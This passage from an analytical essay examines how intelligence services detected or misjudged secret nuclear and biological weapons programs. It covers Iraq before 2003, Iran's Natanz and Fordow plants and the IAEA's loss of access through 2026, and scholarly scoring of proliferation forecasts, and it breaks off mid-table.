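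The judgment about biological weapons depended mostly on an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball, who claimed that Iraq was making germ agents in mobile factories. Hansen (2011), in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*, identifies him as a German-run agent and notes that a country relying on a partner's source has a less direct way to check him. The Germans refused to let American officers question him. Even so, the Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001. Its collectors did not try to verify who he was or what he could have seen, because they thought judging his credibility was the analysts' job. The analysts found him credible partly because his story was detailed and agreed with what they already suspected.

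They had several warnings. The one American who met him, in May 2000, worried that he might be an alcoholic and noticed that he spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite pictures showed a wall across the path his trucks supposedly took. Three other sources seemed to confirm the mobile factories, but one of them later recanted. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already declared another of them a fabricator but had neglected to withdraw his report.

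Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the alleged mobile factories to the UN Security Council in February 2003 without knowing about the CIA's internal doubts about Curveball. The speech damaged the credibility of later American accusations. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reporting in May 2004.

A foreign service had told the CIA that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of yellowcake, a uranium concentrate. The agencies doubted this claim enough to leave it out of the estimate's key judgments. An Italian journalist gave the supposed contract papers to the American embassy in Rome on October 9, 2002, and State Department analysts soon questioned them. The CIA did not examine them critically for months, and in January 2003 President George W. Bush told Congress that Britain had learned of Iraqi attempts to buy uranium in Africa. When the IAEA received the papers, its staff immediately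 recognized them as forgeries. One paper gave the date of a meeting as "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that day was a Friday.

After the war the Iraq Survey Group found that the tubes were best explained by the rocket program. The tubes' strict specifications fit this explanation less well, since Iraq had made earlier rockets from lower-quality tubes, but the group attributed them largely to engineers who feared a demanding boss. It found no sign that Iraq had sought foreign uranium after 1991, and one document showed Iraqi diplomats turning down an offer. Two captured trailers that the CIA had called probable germ factories were almost certainly built to make hydrogen. Saddam still hoped to resume nuclear work once sanctions ended, but his ability to do so had steadily declined.

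### Reading silence as concealment

The two errors were connected, because analysts knew that Iraq had fooled their agencies before 1991 and were determined not to let it happen again. They began to treat contrary evidence as a sign that Iraq was still hiding something. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called it a cover story. Analysts suggested that the wall in Curveball's story might be a temporary structure meant to deceive satellites. The same logic appears in a CIA memo on the mobile factories, which Jervis quotes: "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden".

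Whether such an inference is valid depends on two probabilities. The first is the chance that a search would find nothing if the program existed, and the second is the chance that it would find nothing if there were no program. An analyst should multiply the prior odds of a program by the ratio of the first to the second:

new odds = old odds × P(nothing found, if there is a program) ÷ P(nothing found, if there is none)

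Suppose analysts start out 70 percent sure that a country has a program. In a country without one, a search finds nothing 95 percent of the time and turns up a misleading sign the other 5 percent. The table shows how sure the analysts should be after searches that find nothing. The figures are invented, and the searches are assumed to be independent.

| Chance that concealment defeats one search | Belief after one empty search | Belief after three |
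|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 69% | 66% |
| 50% | 55% | 25% |
| 20% | 33% | 2% |

An analyst can reasonably keep believing in the program only in the first two rows, where concealment makes an empty search about as likely as it would be if no program existed. Even there, the empty search does not strengthen the case for a program. It would do so only if it were more likely with a program than without one. That can happen in unusual cases, such as when a factory has been scrubbed far cleaner than its ordinary business would require, but the CIA memo gave no such reason. It treated each failed search as further evidence of how well Iraq had hidden the factories.

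Searches also count for more when they are independent. If the same roof could have hidden Iraq's work from three satellite passes, those passes should count as roughly one search. Three surprise visits to different sites are harder to defeat with one trick.

On this reasoning, the agencies made opposite mistakes in the two periods. In 1990 they had little access to Iraq and were looking for the wrong equipment, so they would probably have seen few signs of a large program even if one existed. The lack of signs should have reassured them very little, but they treated it as a reason to expect no bomb for years. By early 2003 inspectors could enter buildings that informants had named, and finding nothing there should have considerably lowered the analysts' confidence that Iraq had a program.

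Some of the missing signs would have been hard to hide. Jervis notes that Iraq did not appear to be seeking the other components a centrifuge needs, and that nobody saw the safety equipment expected around trucks making germ weapons. The agencies had also tried hard to question Iraqi scientists, with little result. The agencies rarely asked their officers to report when a well-placed source knew of no program, so analysts had no count of these negative answers.

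Iraq did obstruct inspectors, but it had reasons to behave suspiciously other than hiding weapons. Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons, and he feared that unrestricted inspections would help the United States find and kill him. Some missing anthrax stayed unexplained because scientists had dumped it near one of his palaces and were afraid to tell him. In the analysts' defense, the argument that an innocent government would have cooperated was strong at the time, although it was wrong.

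The use of front companies to buy the tubes was another weak clue. Iraq was under sanctions and also used such companies to buy legitimate goods. It could not lawfully import the tubes even for conventional rockets, so it had reason to hide the order under either explanation.

### Three explanations of the failure

The WMD Commission (2005) told the president that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their prewar judgments. It thought their starting hypothesis was reasonable given Iraq's history, but faulted them for coming to presume it was true. The agencies collected too little, did not check their sources, and failed to tell policymakers how thin the evidence was. The commission was especially critical of their judgment on the tubes, because an even-handed look at known facts should have led analysts to conclude that the tubes were for rockets.

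A British review chaired by Lord Butler, published in July 2004, found that British intelligence had validated its human sources poorly. It also found that British intelligence had tended to overcompensate for earlier underestimates, which let worst-case judgments become the accepted view. Jervis notes that Britain had relied on five human sources, none of whom claimed first-hand knowledge of the weapons programs. The Butler review was less critical than the Americans of the claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, concluding that Britain had separate, credible intelligence to support it. The British government has never published that intelligence, so outsiders cannot settle the disagreement.

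Jervis accepts most of these criticisms but doubts that better work would have produced the right answer. He thinks careful analysts in 2002 should still have concluded that Iraq probably had active programs, but with much less certainty, and should have clearly admitted that the judgment depended mainly on Iraq's past behavior. In his view, the official reports tend to assume that a wrong conclusion must have come from bad reasoning.

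The commission has the better argument about the tubes, because a rocket that Iraq had already declared could have shown what they were for. Jervis is more convincing about the wider judgment in the fall of 2002, when nobody could visit the suspected sites and Saddam's actual motives would have sounded absurd in an intelligence report. The two positions are closer than they first appear, because the estimate would have been much less alarming without the tubes and Curveball. Jervis himself says that two individuals had an outsized influence, Curveball and the CIA analyst who first identified the tubes as centrifuge parts.

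The commission and Jervis differ more over politics. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had influenced the prewar assessments. Jervis largely agrees about the estimate itself, noting that the agencies resisted heavy pressure to connect Iraq with al-Qaeda. But he suspects that analysts stopped reexamining the evidence in the last months before the war because they understood that their leaders had already decided to invade. The commission's own interviews give some support to this kind of worry. The Energy Department had rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, and its representative conceded that the department had not wanted to say otherwise before the war.

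Political pressure in Washington cannot be the whole explanation, because, as far as Jervis could tell, every national intelligence service believed that Iraq had active programs, including those of countries that opposed the war. France and Russia had good reason to expose weaknesses in the American case, yet no competing power's service argued that Iraq had disarmed. Many services made the same assumption based on the same history. At least one service besides Germany's also received Curveball's reports, so agreement between governments could make a single source look like several.

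### Spies and inspectors compared

How much inspectors found in Iraq depended heavily on what they were allowed to do. In the 1980s, IAEA staff checked the material Iraq had declared and missed a weapons program at a site they visited. From 1991, inspectors could demand access to undeclared sites, and they uncovered far more than national intelligence services had found alone. Those services helped by supplying satellite pictures and leads from defectors. Even with that help, inspectors took four years to force Iraq to admit to its germ weapons.

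After the inspectors left in 1998, national intelligence services had to rely on intercepts, satellite pictures and informants. Intercepts were of little use on the nuclear question, and satellite pictures could show new construction at a possible site but very little about its purpose.

Inspectors returned in November 2002 and were soon closer to the truth than the intelligence agencies on the tubes and the Niger papers. UNMOVIC, which had replaced UNSCOM as the body responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, found nothing at a supposed major biological weapons facility. UNMOVIC's leaders did not declare Iraq disarmed, since Iraq had still not accounted for some old stocks, and they asked for more time.

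It is fair to say that by March 2003 outside inspectors had the right answer on the nuclear question and Washington and London refused to believe them, which is a serious criticism of both governments. The Butler review found it "odd" that British intelligence had not reassessed its judgments when the inspectors found so little. It also found that the inspectors had had time to follow only about half of Britain's leads, so their results on biological and chemical weapons were not conclusive.

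The reply does much less to support the idea that rivals can police each other by spying. International inspectors with a right of entry came closest to the truth. Iraq had granted that right after losing one war and again under threat of another, and few states that run covert programs will be in such a weak position. Even then, the accusing governments could dismiss a negative finding as proof that Iraq had hidden its program well. On March 7, 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons program.

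## Iran's nuclear sites, found and made public

Iran is the best modern evidence for the claim that rival intelligence services detect and expose dangerous weapons programs, because foreign services found two hidden enrichment plants there before either had enriched any uranium. Mohamed ElBaradei toured one of them, at Natanz in central Iran, on February 21, 2003, two weeks before he told the Security Council that he had found no revived nuclear program in Iraq. Iranian officials showed him the centrifuges they were installing. American analysts had suspected the site for more than a year.

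American intelligence had long been watching Iran. Hansen recounts that CIA director Robert Gates told Congress in 1992 that Iran wanted nuclear weapons and might have them by 2000. The United States persuaded Argentina and China not to sell Iran sensitive nuclear technology. Even so, American intelligence did not know until 2000 about Iran's growing dealings with A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist whose black-market network sold Iran centrifuges.

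### Natanz and Arak

On August 14, 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, named two secret nuclear sites, Natanz and Arak, at a press conference in Washington. It correctly described Arak as a plant for heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium and turn some of it into plutonium for bombs. It wrongly said that Natanz would make reactor fuel. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*, only some of the group's claims that day proved accurate.

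The exiles credit their own network inside Iran with the discovery. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis disputes this in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006). He relies on a trade journalist, Mark Hibbs, who reported in December 2002 that American analysts had suspected both sites for about a year, based on satellite pictures and purchasing records. The United States had also given the IAEA the coordinates around mid-2002, before the press conference, and ElBaradei confirmed that timing. Lewis believes someone then leaked the information to the exiles, who garbled it.

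Hibbs's report is good evidence that American intelligence found Natanz before the exiles did, but it doesn't show where the exiles got their information. Their mistake about Natanz could equally have come from a garbled leak or from a sympathizer on the building site, who could have known where the halls were without knowing what would go in them. Some journalists have reported that Israeli intelligence was the source. John Negroponte, a former US director of national intelligence, credited opponents of the regime inside Iran, although Lewis (2007), in *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz*, points out that Negroponte did not hold that post in 2002. Lewis also suggests that the exiles' version lasted because American officials did not want to say how they knew.

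Private researchers gave the public the correct description of Natanz. In December 2002 the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a small research group in Washington, released commercial satellite photographs of the site, and its analyst Corey Hinderstein identified it on television as a centrifuge plant. Inspectors entered the site about two months later. Getting from suspicion to inspection took little more than a year, whereas in the Soviet case more than 15 years passed between the treaty taking effect and the first joint protest. The analysts' work was easier because Iran had dug two enormous pits for the underground halls and had bought equipment abroad.

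### How accusations became accepted facts

After the claims about Iraq collapsed, few governments would take an American accusation on trust, but the IAEA gave them a way to check one. A member state passes the agency a lead, such as coordinates or a purchase record. Agency staff compare it with satellite pictures and the accused country's declarations, then ask that country for an explanation and a visit. On site, they wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories in several countries examine the dust. Natural uranium contains almost the same share of uranium-235 everywhere, so even a speck with a higher share shows that someone enriched it. Dust settles in cracks and is hard to remove completely. Even if the accused government calls a document a forgery, it still has to explain any enriched uranium found in the samples.

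Inspectors confirmed a lead about the Kalaye Electric Company, supposedly a watch factory in Tehran, which the exile group publicly named in February 2003. Iran said it had never enriched uranium, and for months it refused to let inspectors take samples at the site. Workers had renovated the building by the time Iran relented in August, but the inspectors' samples still contained enriched uranium. In October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas.

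Dust samples sometimes supported Iran's claims. Inspectors had also found particles of highly enriched uranium at Natanz, which could have meant that Iran was already making bomb material. Iran said the particles had come in on second-hand parts. Pakistan later let the agency examine matching components, and by 2005 the results largely supported Iran's account.

The agency never settled what Iran had done at Parchin, a large military base near Tehran. Inspectors visited parts of it in 2005 and found nothing unusual. Member states later told the agency that Iran had installed a steel chamber there for high-explosive tests relevant to a bomb. In early 2012, inspectors asked to see the building said to house it, and Iran refused. Satellite pictures over the following months showed workers demolishing structures and scraping away soil. ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, entered the building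 in September 2015 and found an empty, refurbished hall. Samples contained two particles of processed uranium, too few to support a conclusion. The agency reported that the alterations had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there.

The demolition was more suspicious than a search that found nothing, because it began soon after inspectors had named the building, when a government with nothing to hide has less reason to start digging. But inspectors could not tell from the demolition what had stood there.

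Hansen notes that China was among the states that gave the agency intelligence on Iran. This made the intelligence more credible, because China had good relations with Iran and its information was hard to dismiss as American propaganda.

### What the 2007 estimate did and didn't cover

Inspectors could establish that Natanz enriched uranium, but not whether Iran's leaders wanted the uranium for power stations or bombs. On December 3, 2007, American intelligence agencies published the main findings of a new estimate, in which they judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003.

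The agencies' conclusion depended heavily on their definition of a weapons program. It covered weapon design and any secret work on converting or enriching uranium, but not Natanz, which Iran had by then declared and inspectors were visiting. Enrichment continued there, and the agencies judged with moderate confidence that Iran would probably be technically able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon sometime between 2010 and 2015.

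The finding surprised almost everyone, because in 2005 the same agencies had been highly confident that Iran was determined to build nuclear weapons. According to Hansen, they set up a separate team to test whether the new information had been planted, and concluded that it was genuine. The finding also made the Bush administration's hard line on Iran more difficult to defend. Mike McConnell, then director of national intelligence, later told the Senate that bomb material matters more than design work. The public had heard that Iran had stopped, but it had stopped only the design work, which was the easier part to resume.

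### Fordow

Inspections at Natanz also led American and allied services to spend several years searching for a second, secret plant. At a White House background briefing, excerpted in The Nation's *Iran Bombshell*, officials explained that Iran could hardly make bomb material at Natanz without the IAEA noticing, so a secret plant was its obvious option.

Ghosh's *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure* reports that the CIA noticed in 2006 that Iran had moved an anti-aircraft battery to a mountain near the city of Qom. The CIA worked on the site with British and French intelligence, but was not highly confident that it was a covert nuclear plant until 2009. In the U.S. government's *Qom Q As*, prepared for the announcement, officials said they had waited for a stronger case before they began planning a joint disclosure with their partners that summer.

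Iran mentioned a new enrichment plant in a letter to the IAEA on September 21, 2009. Three days later the United States, Britain and France gave the agency their evidence, and on September 25 their leaders announced the discovery together in Pittsburgh. In the White House's *Obama, Sarkozy, and Brown on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), President Obama called the plant's size and configuration "inconsistent with a peaceful program". French President Nicolas Sarkozy threatened sanctions if Iran had not changed course by December.

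The intelligence services had found the site years before Iran disclosed it in a letter. Many people assumed that Iran wrote because it knew it had been caught, and Deccan Herald's *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site* presents the letter that way. But Inter Press Service argued that American intelligence did not know why Iran had written.

Iran denied breaking any rule. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of its atomic energy organization, said Iran could have waited another year before disclosing the plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., allies to press Iran for free access to facility*. He was relying on an older rule that required notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran had agreed in 2003 to declare new plants as soon as it decided to build them, but announced in 2007 that it was returning to the older rule. The IAEA held that no country could make that change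 alone.

The plant, known as Fordow, had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. The nuclear industry measures enrichment effort in separative work units, and enriching a year's fuel for a large power reactor takes roughly 100,000 of them. If each of Iran's early machines produced 0.9 units a year, Fordow would have needed nearly 40 years to enrich that much fuel. The table gives the ideal effort for 25 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium, about enough for one bomb.

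| Starting material | Separative work units needed | Time for 3,000 early machines |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 4,800 | 21 months |
| Uranium at 3.5 percent, as in power reactor fuel | 1,350 | 6 months |
| Uranium at 20 percent | 260 | 5 weeks |
| Uranium at 60 percent | 56 | 8 days |

Specialists disagreed about whether Fordow would have been useful for making a bomb. Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* lists the competing calculations from late 2009. The Federation of American Scientists thought the plant too small to be useful for either civilian or weapons purposes, while the Institute for Science and International Security calculated a higher output. The table suggests that the time needed depended heavily on the starting material. Fordow would have been slow using natural uranium, but partly enriched uranium from Natanz would have cut the time by more than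 two-thirds.

The discovery of Fordow also made outsiders worry more that Iran had other secret sites. Carnegie Endowment (2009) pointed out that a secret centrifuge plant needs uranium gas, and that Iran would probably not risk diverting it from the inspected conversion plant at Isfahan, so there might be a secret conversion plant as well. Inspectors have never found one built to supply Fordow. In a diplomatic cable published by Scoop, the State Department told its embassies how to answer questions about other suspect places that an exile group had just named. They were to say that these were not Fordow, and that Washington was monitoring "many suspect sites".

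The discovery also raised a question about the 2007 estimate. According to the Arms Control Association's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*, American officials maintained that Fordow did not by itself contradict the estimate. But the agencies had counted secret enrichment as part of a weapons program, and had judged with moderate confidence that the program was still halted in mid-2007.

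The answer depends on when the tunnels became an enrichment project. Salehi said that in 2008 his organization took over a military ammunition dump there. Global Issues' *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009) reports that an ISIS analyst who examined pictures from 2004 and 2005 also thought the site had begun as a military tunnel. If Salehi's date is right, the site doesn't contradict the estimate. But if Iran already meant the site for enrichment in 2006, when the battery appeared, the agencies had missed part of the work they said had stopped. The early pictures don't show what Iran intended in 2006.

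Inspectors entered Fordow in late October 2009 and found no centrifuges installed. Such a plant is unlikely to be caught much earlier. The Security Council imposed its heaviest sanctions yet on Iran in June 2010, but Iran still finished the plant and began enriching uranium there to 20 percent around the end of 2011.

### The archive

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, and not at Fordow, in return for relief from sanctions. That December the IAEA closed its investigation of Iran's past weapons work. It concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and that some activities had continued until 2009.

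In January 2018 Israeli agents removed a large part of Iran's weapons records from a warehouse in Tehran. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented them on television on April 30. Israel said it had about 55,000 pages and 55,000 computer files. Most dated from before the halt and described a plan for five warheads, each of about ten kilotons.

American agencies had said more than ten years earlier that Iran had once worked on a bomb. The archive added drawings, photographs, names and places. It also contained papers from late 2003 about continuing some of the work under civilian cover. From these, ISIS analysts argued that Iran had scattered its weapons program and had not really ended it. Their reading is compatible with the activities the IAEA had traced up to 2009, but plans written in 2003 cannot show how much of the work Iran went on to do. Iranian officials called the whole archive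 a fabrication.

President Trump withdrew from the 2015 agreement eight days after Netanyahu's presentation. He had been promising to leave it since his election campaign, so the archive probably helped him justify the decision more than it caused it. Inspectors were reporting at the time that Iran was keeping to the enrichment limits, and proof that Iran had lied about its past nuclear work therefore helped end an agreement that was restraining its program.

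The archive and other Israeli information also gave inspectors new places to look. In September 2018 Netanyahu named a warehouse in Turquzabad, a district of Tehran. Iran had cleared it by the time inspectors took samples early the next year, but inspectors still found particles of processed uranium. In 2020, after months of refusals, Iran let them into two more places, and they found uranium there too. The agency eventually dropped its questions about one of these, but it never received an explanation it considered credible for the uranium at the other, Varamin, or at Turquzabad.

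### The finding of June 2025 and the loss of access

These old traces led to the IAEA's most serious finding against Iran in almost 20 years. On June 12, 2025, the agency's board ruled that Iran had broken its inspection agreement by failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material at several undeclared sites. Nineteen of the board's 35 members voted for the resolution, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it, and 11 members abstained.

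The board had not found that Iran was building a bomb, and American intelligence had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one. Israel said it had newer evidence of work on a weapon, but outsiders could not examine that evidence. Israel attacked Iran on June 13, and the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on June 22.

Inspectors stopped work when the bombing began and left the country at the end of the month, according to the agency's report, which the Iranian news site Tabnak printed as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. In September 2025 it agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections, and inspectors visited some undamaged sites. But Britain, France and Germany had the old UN sanctions restored that month, and in November Iran declared the Cairo agreement over. A second war with Israel and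 the United States began on February 28, 2026, and the heavy fighting wound down in April. In June, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* (Pandey, 2026) reported that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, expected inspectors to regain access under an interim deal between Washington and Tehran.

By mid-November, inspectors had reached only the power station at Bushehr. In its November 13 report, the agency said it could not locate or verify 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. A year earlier, Grossi had said that the highly enriched stock, enriched to up to 60 percent, would be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*.

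Mediafax's *Mister în jurul unei instalații nucleare din Iran* reports that in March 2026 Grossi believed a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan. In June he described a "widespread impression" that the stock had not moved since the first attacks. This is a reasonable guess, but no inspector has seen the material since then. On November 18, Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* quoted him as saying that the agency could not say where it was or what had happened to it.

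Iran also has an enrichment plant at Isfahan that no inspector has seen. Iran declared it on June 12, 2025, and the agency planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that the agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. The agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years.

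National services may know more than they have published. The State Department is offering $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear work, which suggests that the US government lacks some information, though it might also want to confirm what it already suspects. Intelligence services would need to find a site much smaller than Natanz, because most of the enrichment work goes into reaching 60 percent. About 170 of Iran's more advanced centrifuges, at perhaps five separative work units each a year, could produce the 56 units in the last row of the table in about three and a half weeks. They could fit in an ordinary industrial building. None of this shows that Iran has diverted the material, and the agency has been careful not to claim that it has.

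The attacks also gave Iran a reason, or at least an excuse, to keep out inspectors, who had been in its facilities almost every day before June 2025. Military action has twice followed the agency's findings, and Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using inspections as legal cover for their strikes. Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, says the request to see the damaged sites is probably meant to measure how well American weapons worked.

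### Did exposure stop the program, slow it or only reveal it?

The case that exposure stopped any of Iran's nuclear work rests on the fall of 2003, when Iran halted its weapons design work. This was about a year after the press conference, and inspectors were finding uranium dust in places Iran had lied about. In the 2007 estimate, the American agencies attributed the halt mainly to scrutiny and pressure following the exposure of Iran's undeclared nuclear work. Their judgment deserves weight because they had classified sources for it. But American troops had just overthrown the governments of two of Iran's neighbors, one of them over alleged weapons programs, and Hansen credits both the disclosures and fear of American military power for Iran's decision to accept inspections. It is hard to say whether exposure would have been enough without the military threat.

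Broader evidence suggests that exposure slowed the program. Iran suspended enrichment for most of the period from late 2003 to early 2006, and in 2006 it had only slightly more than 160 centrifuges running. Under the 2015 agreement, it shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium and removed about two-thirds of its installed machines. Negotiators could not have set limits on Natanz and Fordow without knowing they existed. Gates had warned of a possible bomb by 2000, and no public evidence shows that Iran has built one since. Exposure does not explain all of this delay, because Iran also had technical trouble, and foreign governments sabotaged its equipment and blocked its purchases.

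The program's growth supports the view that exposure only revealed it. Iran had about 3,000 centrifuges in 2007 and roughly 19,000 by late 2013, nearly all in plants that rivals had exposed. Once Natanz was public, Iran defended it as a peaceful right under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had less to lose by expanding it. *The Nuclear Proliferation Challenge* (Sokolski, 2018) found a similar pattern in eight other proliferation cases. Governments that failed to act effectively had rarely lacked timely intelligence. They usually valued other priorities more or saw no good option.

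The record best supports the view that exposure slowed Iran. It probably also helped stop the warhead work, which Iran could not defend as civilian. Iran could openly claim a right to enrichment, so exposure slowed that work only while other governments had something to offer in return for restraint. The United States withdrew that offer in 2018. From 2019 on, inspectors reported Iran's main steps beyond the agreed limits, including its move to 60 percent enrichment in April 2021, but their reports did not bring Iran back within those limits.

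## How often intelligence services have been right about secret weapons programs

Famous cases such as the Soviet Union, Iraq and Iran are a poor guide to how often intelligence services are right. Measuring that rate requires collecting ordinary judgments as well as dramatic ones and scoring them all by the same rule. A CIA estimator once tried to work out a "batting average" for nearly 20 years of National Intelligence Estimates, but gave up because he reckoned he would have to go through at least 25,000 separate judgments.

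Scholars have since produced rates for nuclear weapons by asking narrower questions. None of the studies below covers germ weapons.

### Predicting who would seek the bomb

*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021) scored close to 200 American judgments from 1957 to 1966 about whether particular countries wanted nuclear weapons or would come to want them. The estimates usually looked ten years ahead. Miller counted a judgment as correct if it gave better than even odds to something that happened, or worse than even odds to something that didn't. Nearly 80 percent were correct. Another 54 judgments, about a fifth of the total, used words like "could" or "might" and were too vague to score.

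Success rates changed sharply between periods, which the overall figure doesn't show. Miller's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* gives the rates for each period, and readers can use them to calculate the number of each kind of error.

| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts predicted that a country would seek the bomb, and it did | 14 | 43 |
| Analysts predicted that it would, and it didn't (false alarm) | 18 | 8 |
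| Analysts predicted that it wouldn't, and it did (miss) | 4 | 13 |
| Analysts predicted that it wouldn't, and it didn't | 7 | 92 |
| Share of all judgments that were correct | 49% | 87% |
| Share of real seekers that analysts caught | 78% | 77% |
| Share of non-seekers that analysts wrongly suspected | 72% | 8% |

Someone who always answered "no" would have been right 58 percent of the time in the late 1950s and 64 percent in the 1960s. American analysts did worse than this in the late 1950s and much better in the 1960s, but almost all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. They became no better at identifying the countries that did want a bomb.

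Miller thinks the analysts learned from their early mistakes, and the appendix makes a decent case against other explanations. America's first photographic satellites, Corona, began flying in 1959, but they watched countries such as China and India, while the forecasts improved most for allies such as West Germany and Japan. President Kennedy made the spread of nuclear weapons a higher priority, but he took office after the improvement had begun. A similar estimate from 1974 scored 89 percent, so the gain seems to have lasted. Still, the learning explanation depends heavily on two bad years, and West Germany and Japan account for a fifth of the judgments.

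A good score on this test is also weak evidence of an ability to find hidden sites, because analysts could correctly predict that a government would want the bomb without knowing where it was working on one. Analysts got nine of their 11 judgments about Israel right, yet American intelligence took years to discover the reactor Israel was building for its weapons program.

### Estimating how far a program had come

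Alexander Bollfrass, a political scientist, spent several years in government archives comparing how American, British, West German and East German intelligence had tracked nuclear programs during the Cold War. He summarized the results in 2018 for Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public. Well over 90 percent of British and American estimates were correct, while half of the West and East German estimates were wrong. Since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates.

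If 8 percent of a service's estimates are wrong, that ratio means about seven in every hundred are too low and fewer than one is too high. An underestimated program is further along than its rivals think, so they have less time to respond. Bollfrass also found that services did worse on larger and more complex programs, and on programs that relied on imports, which is surprising because foreign purchases ought to leave a trail. Intelligence was better where IAEA inspections were stricter.

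Other scholars have reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount examined American intelligence on 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to build nuclear weapons. Their 2006 conference paper, *Misunderestimation*, found that the United States had overestimated programs much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right, mainly because policy distorted the analysis. They published a later version, *Misestimation*, in 2014. Koch reports nine overestimates out of 16 in *Weapons grade*, a 2010 profile of Montgomery.

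Many authors agree that forecasts of nuclear proliferation have been too pessimistic. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) surveyed forecasts made since the start of the Cold War and found that most overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy predicted 10 to 20 new nuclear states by 1975. The National Interest's *The End of Nuclear Proliferation?* counts only two, Israel and India, though China also tested a bomb in 1964. Pelopidas (2011) argues that American experts and policymakers have shared a "proliferation paradigm", a view of nuclear history that shapes their expectations. The latest list of likely candidates, from the think tank CNAS (2026), examines South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, and no one will be able to judge its accuracy for years.

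Part of the contradiction comes from comparing different questions. Kennedy was predicting how many more states would have the bomb, while Miller scored judgments about which countries wanted it. On questions like these, people did raise false alarms, at least early on. In 1957 and 1958, these made up 18 of the 22 errors in Miller's data. From 1960 on, misses outnumbered false alarms by 13 to 8, so which error was more common depends on the years studied.

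But this doesn't explain the disagreement between Montgomery and Bollfrass, because both were judging estimates of how far a program had come. Their methods differ in other ways. Montgomery gives each country a single verdict and goes back to Germany in the 1940s, whereas Bollfrass scores individual estimates and found his ten-to-one ratio only from the 1960s on. Scorers also have to decide how to treat conditional statements. In 1965, British intelligence thought India could test a device within 12 to 18 months of deciding to. India tested one nine years later. Scorers could count that as an overestimate or, because India hadn't made the decision in 1965, as a judgment that was never put to the test.

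Later discoveries can also overturn the scoring. In 2010 Montgomery doubted the American claim that North Korea had a developed uranium enrichment program. That November, North Korea showed visitors a working enrichment plant.

The evidence that intelligence services habitually exaggerate is therefore good for early forecasts of who would want the bomb, but much weaker for estimates of programs already under way. Some of the worst errors about existing programs were underestimates. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* recounts that American agencies thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in 1953, four years later than it did.

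### India and Argentina through three services' eyes

Bollfrass (2021), in *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, examined how the United States, Britain and West Germany assessed India and Argentina from the 1960s through the 1980s. A minority of the assessments were clear overestimates. He concluded that the services did not habitually exaggerate the danger except where they expected an arms race.

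In August 1972 American agencies thought the odds were roughly even that India would test a nuclear device in the next several years and call it peaceful. India did so in May 1974, but by then the Americans had stopped paying close attention, and they gave no warning. A later American review found that analysts had paid little attention to the few reports about Indian intentions, and that each intelligence collector had assumed someone else was responsible for finding hard evidence. British intelligence wrote in December 1973 that India might develop nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes. Both countries' services had expected India to respect the conditions that foreign suppliers had placed on its reactors, but India made its plutonium in a reactor supplied by Canada. After the test, they overestimated how eager India was to build an arsenal.

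West Germany had fewer spies but sold nuclear technology abroad, so it knew the equipment well. It avoided errors largely by making few predictions.

Bollfrass found that more information helped analysts describe a country's equipment but did not reliably help them understand what its leaders intended. Spying harder may therefore not reveal a rival's intentions. Sometimes it could not have done so, because the leaders had not yet decided what to do.

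### Six shorter cases

The table gives approximate dates, because governments rarely announce when they start a secret program, and services rarely say when they first suspected one.

| Program | Start | When a foreign service recognized it | When the public learned | Main means of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's Dimona reactor | Decision in 1955, construction by 1958 | Late 1960 | December 1960 | Reports from people in Israel, added to aerial photographs |
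| China's first bomb | 1955 | By 1960 | September 1964, when Washington said a test was near | Aerial and satellite photographs |
| India's first test | Device work resumed in 1972 | Long-standing suspicion, but no warning of the test | May 1974 | India's own announcement |
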